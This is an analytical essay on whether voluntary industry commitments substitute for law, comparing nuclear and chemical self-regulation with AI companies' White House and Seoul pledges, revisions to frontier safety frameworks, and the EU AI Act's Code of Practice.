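The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator, licenses the reactors and can close them. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, but King and Lenox describe two occasions on which it chose to show its assessment to the NRC. Each time the NRC then inspected for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years without getting it to change. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure had an effect, but mainly once the NRC's shutdown was costing the owner money every day.

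Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a detailed case study. Every US operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect hard to separate from the NRC's.

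INPO mostly strengthened binding regulation, because it found problems that a small government staff might have missed and the NRC could act on the worst. In training, however, it replaced a rule for several years. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set requirements for training plant workers, but in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead. A public-interest group sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had asked for something mandatory. That ruling led the NRC to issue a binding rule in 1993, based on the approach to training that INPO already used.

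### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation began as a voluntary promise and is now part of how the EU enforces a law. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and several others agreed, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. They reported on their own progress. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the companies applied it unevenly and that there were no good indicators of whether it worked.

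A stricter version of the code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. By then the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the manipulation of elections, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. On 1 July 2025 the voluntary code became a code of conduct under the Act. Regulators can use the code as a benchmark, though signing it does not guarantee that a platform complies with the law. Independent auditors must check each year whether the largest platforms that signed have kept their commitments.

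The EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation may have taken some pressure off legislators in 2018, but it did not stop them for long. It gave them a draft to improve and showed them what was missing. The Digital Services Act then made the code harder to ignore. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023 but is still subject to the Act's own duties.

The change also gave companies that expected stricter checks a reason to promise less, since they could choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before they became part of the legal framework. A regulator in this position has to choose between a longer list of promises that nobody can enforce and a shorter list that auditors will check.

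### When companies do what they promised

All these cases involve a whole industry, so it is hard to tell which feature of a programme made companies behave well. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared individual US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations could receive lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined whether facilities that committed to police themselves in this way complied better afterwards.

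Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their commitments.

Short and Toffel's result on threats is compatible with the bargaining models, in which a stronger threat gets a better promise. Those models mostly explain what a company will agree to, while Short and Toffel measured what happened afterwards. Suppose a regulator tells ten factories to start policing themselves or face prosecution. All ten may sign, including several that would never have volunteered and have no plans to change. If only three volunteer without a threat, those three probably mean it. A regulator who relies on threats to get signatures therefore needs inspections afterwards, especially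 at the worst companies.

The study was not an experiment, so facilities that volunteered may have differed from the others in ways that Short and Toffel could not fully measure. Their fairly modest conclusion is that self-policing can be useful alongside ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

### How a promise affects demand for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how companies' promises affect demand for environmental rules. ("Preempt" here means "forestall".) They surveyed voters, activists and government officials, all of whom ask for such rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

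In the experiments, relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

This supports the model in which companies improve just enough that citizens stop campaigning. Even activists and officials, who presumably know more about regulation than most voters, responded to modest action. Officials matter especially because they can drop a proposal even if public opinion hasn't changed. Because full participation is important, companies that want to avoid a law also have a reason to recruit their rivals. On this evidence, a joint AI commitment should reduce demand for a law less if it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

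Still, participants in an experiment of this kind usually respond soon after reading about a promise, while legislators also hear from lobbyists and may learn years later that a company broke its word. A promise can also alert people to a problem as well as reassure them. Other experiments have found that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for a law, though the results depend on people's politics.

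### What separates the cases, and how AI differs

Responsible Care and INPO both began after disasters, and both relied on executives feeling ashamed in front of their peers. The main differences were that outsiders inspected the nuclear plants and the NRC could close a plant. King's later account, published by the Tuck School of Business, lists similar features in effective programmes, including impartial checks and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, also works under a public regulator.

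A clear measure seems to affect the political outcome more than it affects how companies behave. The carmakers missed their 140-gram target, but having a number made the failure obvious and gave the EU a unit to use in a law. Outsiders could hardly show that a chemical company had broken a promise of "ongoing reduction". It also helps if the measure applies to each company, because an industry average can conceal the worst performers' results.

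AI differs from these industries in ways that could help or hinder voluntary programmes. Only a few companies build frontier models, which should make a joint programme easier to run. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to pay more than their share of the cost. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry. An AI company might therefore spend money on a rival's safety to avoid a scandal that would hurt them both.

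But AI companies compete with each other far more than nuclear operators did. When INPO began, most US power companies had local monopolies and regulators set their prices, so one operator could explain a safety fix to another without losing customers. An AI lab that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its lead. King and Lenox note that antitrust law also often limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other, which makes it harder for an industry body to discipline its members.

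The pace of AI development is a larger problem, as it was in Wildeford's comparison with aviation. The carmakers had ten years to meet their target, and no company could owe a penalty until three years after the missed deadline. The delay led to some extra emissions, but cars posed much the same kind of danger in 2012 as in 1998. A lab could release several generations of models in that time, and a safety promise written for the first might not cover what the last can do.

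Finally, there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Regulators can measure grams of CO2 or pounds of arsenic, but companies can still do better on the test than in practice. European cars' emissions on the road, for example, fell by much less than the official figures suggested. With an AI model, a reassuring test result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" for lack of public data. Anyone comparing the safety of labs that signed a commitment with that of labs that did not would first have to decide what to measure.

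## How well AI companies have kept commitments that no law enforced

Few of the AI companies' promises contain a number, so checking whether they were kept is harder than checking a carmaker's average emissions. Researchers who scored the companies had to turn vague promises into questions they could answer. Meanwhile, some companies rewrote their promises.

### What the companies promised, and for how long

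In the White House commitments of July 2023, AI companies made eight promises. They said they would test their models, share information about dangers, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also said they would label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on major new models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

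These promises stay in effect until regulations cover substantially the same issues, so they function as a temporary substitute for a law. The clause that says this also suggests that the signatories expected a law. But it doesn't oblige them to support one, and it sets no end date for the promises, so they can substitute for a law indefinitely.

The clause doesn't specify which law would end the promises, or whether a weak one would be enough. If a company has promised outside tests before every major release and Congress then requires one outside test a year, the company could drop its promise and do less testing than before, because the statute covers substantially the same issue.

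It is also unclear whether Biden's executive order of October 2023 ended the companies' promises on testing and reporting by setting requirements on the same subjects. If it did, neither the promises nor the requirements remained after Trump revoked the order in 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) take the view in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments survived. Nobody was responsible for settling such questions, because the commitments did not say who would hold the companies accountable, as AP reported on the day they were announced (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, 2023).

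The Seoul commitments of May 2024 committed signatories to publishing a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies published one and six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, published similar documents, according to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Six of the 20 companies therefore broke their promise, and the commitments provided no penalty for doing so.

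The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a phrase in the text. The commitment on testing, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its own models, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks on the White House's list. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their coauthors.

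The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
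| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for labelling is too high because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any promise. The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the score sheet. Protecting model weights ranks last on either average.

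The study's main limitation is that it counts only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. A low score for protecting model weights may therefore reflect secrecy rather than weak security. The commitments didn't require companies to describe their defences in detail, and doing so would help thieves.

This excuse doesn't work for the promise to publish reports. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues credited only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) with publishing safety evaluations. Some of the others may have had nothing they were bound to publish, because the main model scored for each company may have been too weak to fall under the promise, even though the September 2023 version lowered the threshold from the industry's best models to the company's own best.

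The scoring was also generous where commitments were vaguely worded. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't mean that the promise changed what a company did. The study has no scores from before July 2023, and the first signatories already tested their models. All six top scorers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety. Membership may have helped them, but companies that already took safety seriously were probably more likely to join.

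### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A framework can also be too weak to mean much, even if the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, rated the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how the company finds risks, how it decides which are too large, how it reduces them, and who is in charge.

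A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets in exemplary detail. A phrase such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The median framework scored 18% overall. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%.

These scores show that the frameworks contain few promises definite enough to break, so they aren't evidence that companies broke any. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which let the company decide later whether a result qualifies. Most also made their promises to pause discretionary, and management usually made the final decision.

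Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. One could object that their benchmark, which they accept is aspirational, unfairly judges a young industry by standards that nuclear operators took decades to develop, but the 54% figure relies only on practices that AI companies already use. The gap was widest in governance, where copying would earn 75% against a median of 20%. Technical difficulty can't explain much of that gap, because setting up a risk committee or appointing an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

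The ratings are based on what each framework says, so they can overrate a company that doesn't follow its own. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. That is a reason for some caution about G42's rank, though readers can use the published reasoning to check each score.

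A later study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), rates what companies do as well as what they write. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The table shows results from the three studies for companies that appear in at least two of them. The studies measure different things, so the figures in a row do not show a trend.

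| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
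| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and some of its 37 indicators reflect that. One is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. Even so, the institute's ranking of the leading companies is similar to the rankings in the other two studies.

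The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The timing suggests that binding rules improved these voluntary frameworks, although the companies would probably have updated them anyway as their models became more capable. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework two years after promising one in Seoul.

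### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

A company can avoid breaking a voluntary commitment by rewriting it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give outside testers some information.

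Google DeepMind made a similar but smaller change. Its earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". It also allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that its model added little to the risk that competitors' models already posed.

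Some revisions correct mistakes, and a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public text. Stelling and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments had already obtained a similar promise at Seoul, where signatories agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the xAI and Google DeepMind changes.

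Anthropic described earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic explained the change.

Anthropic's old pledge always had an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed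 to correct them.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund report a second reason for the change, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because announcing it could force a costly pause.

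Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations if the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and that delay will last until Anthropic's own safeguards are as good.

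Under both promises, Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence about its rivals. It may go ahead if one rival is careful and another is reckless, or if it can't tell how careful they are. The committed developers in Han and colleagues' model are also careful only under certain conditions, but each knows whether the other has committed, and a penalty deters cheating.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a similar exception that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum defends such exceptions on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at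 a disadvantage.

Critics reply that when companies tie their standards to their competitors', those standards can only be as strong as the weakest company's. If Anthropic may relax because OpenAI has, and OpenAI may relax because xAI has, each company can follow its own policy while they all become less safe. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

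Williams and Freund also worry about losing the pause as a warning to governments. If a leading lab had stopped work because its model was too dangerous, governments might have acted. A lab that reports an unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model will not get the same reaction. Still, they came to see the new policy more favourably than they did at first, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises, which cover some models it uses only internally.

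Anthropic's argument about incentives is plausible, but it counts against relying on voluntary commitments. If pausing alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, a promise to pause can't replace a law when a pause would matter most. Anthropic comes close to saying this itself when it writes that the best way to apply its safety recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, the company should campaign harder for such rules.

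Anthropic's change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds. That promise makes no exception for what rivals do. However, the Seoul text says that signatories' approaches "may evolve" if they explain why. Anthropic can cite that sentence, but if it covers removing a central promise, a signatory can withdraw almost any commitment by publishing its reasons.

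### Restraint that no law required

Companies have also restricted the release of their models when no law required it. Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and write working attacks on them, for as little as $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The public got access to a successor, Fable 5, only in June 2026, with added safeguards.

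Anthropic appears to have done more than it had promised by holding back the model, since the February 2026 version of its written policy doesn't mention cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund. It may have acted out of concern for the public, but it also had reason to fear blame for a wave of attacks, or government intervention. Fear of intervention would have been realistic, since the Commerce Department ordered even the safeguarded Fable 5 off the market within days. The case therefore shows that a company may hold back a model when no statute requires it, but not that it would do so without the threat of government intervention.

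Refusing a customer is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the company money. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But the Future of Life Institute also lists Anthropic among four companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. A company will struggle to enforce such limits if it cannot see how customers use its model.

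In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and no company offered to stop first. Companies can't arrange such a pause by themselves, because governments would have to agree on the terms and check that everyone had stopped.

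### Which promises companies keep

The results fit a commercial explanation fairly well. Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported what its models could do, information it also uses to sell them. Far fewer published safety evaluations, which can embarrass a company and rarely win it customers. Segerson's argument about harm to third parties would predict this difference.

Companies also often keep the easiest part of a promise but not the harder parts. All 16 earned the point for joining a suitable forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the Institute access to their models. Eight companies showed that they used outside testers, but only those two showed that they tested for every risk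 on the White House's list.

Visibility only partly explains which commitments companies kept. Half the companies scored zero on their promise to reward people for reporting flaws, although such a reward works only if outsiders know about it and costs little compared with training a model. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that unclear company policies leave outside researchers afraid of legal action. A company may also not want outsiders to look for flaws that it would then have to fix.

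Companies' reluctance to give up control over their decisions may explain some of the differences in how well they kept commitments that cost and visibility don't explain. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, ten of the 12 companies described fairly well how they decide whether to release a model. But all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Executives keep control of a decision when they write down the procedure for making it, whereas an auditor or an independent report can force them to act.

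Companies sometimes keep demanding promises. Under its old policy, Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security against theft. Williams and Freund note that this took great effort, and that version 3.0 of the policy keeps these protections whatever competitors do. Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to do difficult work it might otherwise have put off. But version 3.0 also turned a stricter standard, protection against theft by hostile states, into a recommendation for the whole industry. The ASL-3 protections were specific and already in place, and Anthropic could maintain them without stopping work on new models, whereas the stricter standard might have required it to stop while its rivals continued.

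## How the EU AI Act gives a voluntary code legal effect

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them and reduce their risks. Companies can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company can refuse to sign the Code, or leave it later, but it must still meet the Act's requirements. Without such a law, a company that drops a promise from its own safety framework may have no remaining duty.

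### The duties and the Code

The Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The full list is in *Article 53* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have further duties. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

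The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text of these further duties. Under Article 55(1), the provider must:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it;
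- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware with "an adequate level of cybersecurity".

The Code supplies detail that the Act leaves out. The Act does not specify how many people should test whether a model can help with pathogens, or for how long, and "adequate" security could mean a password policy or a guarded data centre.

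Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it complies. It can rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once that standard exists, the provider can follow it instead. The provider can also show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. A company that refuses to sign the code therefore has to work out its own method and defend it to the Commission.

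Under Article 56, the AI Office organises the drafting of a code, and providers, academics and campaign groups can take part. Thirteen independent experts led the work on this Code and published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 1 August, according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The duties took effect the next day. If the Code had not been ready by then, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself under Article 56(9).

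In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies that refuse an agreement may face no law. But the AI Act has already passed, so companies that refuse to cooperate face the same duties, with details that somebody else has written. They therefore have less to gain from holding out for a weak agreement, although they can still try to make the details easy to meet.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" in the EU. Such approval might have given the code more weight against companies that had not signed. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It can still impose common rules.

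### What a signature is worth

Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers, but following the Code does not. The preamble to the Omnibus states this and gives it as a reason why codes do not need formal approval.

For example, the Commission might suspect that a lab's tests of whether its model could help with cyberattacks were too easy. If the lab had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Commission would have to presume that the lab had complied with Article 55 unless the Commission could show otherwise. If the lab had followed the Code, rather than only signing it, the lab would have records to offer as evidence in its favour, but the Commission could still conclude that the testing fell short.

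The lack of a presumption makes signing less attractive, but it also limits the damage from a badly written code. If following the Code guaranteed compliance, any loophole companies got into it would also be a loophole in the law.

Signing a code can also affect the size of a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, while the cap for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider has made under a code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but Article 101 does not say that these commitments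 must count in the provider's favour. A company that made a real effort to follow the Code has a good argument for leniency, but one that signed mainly to reassure regulators might not.

Article 93(3) of the Act also lets the Commission make a provider's voluntary offer binding. If the Commission raises a systemic risk with a provider and the provider offers to fix it, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Omnibus added a similar procedure for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. If the company breaks a commitment that the AI Office has made binding, the Office can reopen the case and impose a fine. Companies have a reason to make such offers because they would rather choose the remedy than have the Commission choose it. The threat of an imposed remedy therefore works as it does in the bargaining models, except that the resulting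 promise is enforceable.

### The ten safety and security commitments

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for providers of models with systemic risk. The third chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), contains ten commitments. Many of them build on practices that companies had already described in their frontier safety frameworks.

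| Commitment | What some companies already did | What the chapter adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Adopt a safety and security framework | Published their own frameworks | A state-of-the-art framework, which the company reviews at least yearly and gives to the AI Office |
| 2. Identify systemic risks | Listed dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a search for others |
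| 3. Analyse the risks | Tested models before major releases | Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is, and monitoring after release |
| 4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Set capability thresholds, often vague | Measurable levels of risk and a safety margin |
| 5. Put safeguards in the model | Trained models to refuse, and filtered their answers | Safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them |
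| 6. Protect the model from theft | Secured model weights | A stated security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers |
| 7. Report on each model | Published model cards when they chose to | A report to the AI Office, which the company keeps up to date |
| 8. Assign responsibility for risk | Set up risk committees, in some cases | Defined roles, enough resources, and no retaliation against staff who raise concerns |
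| 9. Report serious incidents | Promised little | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 10. Keep records and publish summaries | Published frameworks and some test results | Records for ten years, and public summaries where these help to assess or reduce risks |

The four risks in the second commitment are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Most company frameworks already covered the first two. Fewer covered manipulation, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories three months before the Code appeared.

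A lab preparing to release a model would follow the steps roughly in order. It would identify ways the model could cause large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. It would test for that ability, often with outside evaluators, and estimate the risk. Then it would compare that estimate with a level it had set beforehand, leaving a margin in case the testers had missed something. If the risk was acceptable, it could release the model and explain its reasoning to the AI Office, including details it would not put in a public model card.

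The company still sets its own level of acceptable risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must now justify its choice to an authority that can demand documents, test the model and impose fines. This meets the second and third conditions in Rost's account of accountability, which purely voluntary frameworks mostly do not. The chapter makes no express exception for a company whose rivals are reckless. Anthropic and OpenAI have such exceptions in their own policies, but to use them they would have to persuade the AI Office that a risk had become acceptable because others were already taking it.

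The words "state-of-the-art" in the first commitment could have a large effect. METR (2025), which wrote a sample framework combining the Code's requirements with California's, reads them as requiring companies to meet and exceed best practice. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score about three times as high as the median one in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. Most signatories would have to rewrite much of their frameworks if the AI Office adopted METR's reading, but the phrase would change very little if the office accepted whatever most companies do as the state of the art.

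On some subjects the Code requires more than the text of the Act does. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act contains relatively little about the malicious misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), whereas the Code requires extensive measures against misuse. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that Article 55 requires less. The Commission would probably reply that the Code shows what a careful provider can do.

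### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

According to Euronews (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. A later version of the European Commission's list names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
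| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means | Must show other adequate means |
| Systemic-risk duties | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means |
| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All three chapters | One chapter | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | The same |

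In a hypothetical example, following the Code would cost a company €30 million, while its own method would cost €20 million but have a 25% chance of rejection by the Commission. Rejection would add €60 million in repeated tests and legal fees, so the company's own method would cost 20 + 0.25 × 60 = €35 million on average, and it should sign. If the chance of rejection were only 10%, its own method would cost €26 million on average, and it should refuse. Companies therefore have more reason to sign when they expect the Commission to examine the alternatives closely.

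xAI announced its choice in July 2025, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It objected to other parts of the Code, especially those on copyright. Splitting the Code into chapters therefore brought in a company that might have rejected the whole. But the signature did not make xAI's public framework stricter, since the final version, published the following month, was weaker than the draft. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, and xAI may have planned to give it a fuller document in private.

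Meta refused to sign the Code, objecting that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI, Euronews reported. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Code still serves as a benchmark for its measures. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that companies that have not signed could compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. It also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information.

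Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Code is less voluntary than the Seoul commitments were, because refusing to sign has a drawback. But that drawback is mostly the work of showing compliance with the AI Act, which binds Meta anyway, and Meta was free to decide that signing was worse.

### Whether companies weakened the Code

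Companies helped draft a text that regulators would later use to judge them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that giving providers wide discretion and involving industry in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had better access than other participants, including separate workshops with the experts in charge.

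At least one important change went in the direction the critics feared. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, and discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks in the final Code. This left a compulsory list closer to what companies already tested for.

This is consistent with the lobbying explanation but doesn't prove it. The drafters may have thought that tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons were more developed, or that other EU laws dealt better with discrimination. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a company that ignored discrimination would risk breaching that requirement.

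Defenders of the process reply that rules written without the companies would be unworkable, because the companies have much of the knowledge about testing frontier models. An outsider might require a six-month test for a model that its developer will replace in four months. The history of the Act's other main set of duties somewhat supports this reply.

Those duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. Because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late, the Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for general-purpose models started on time, about three weeks after the Code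 appeared.

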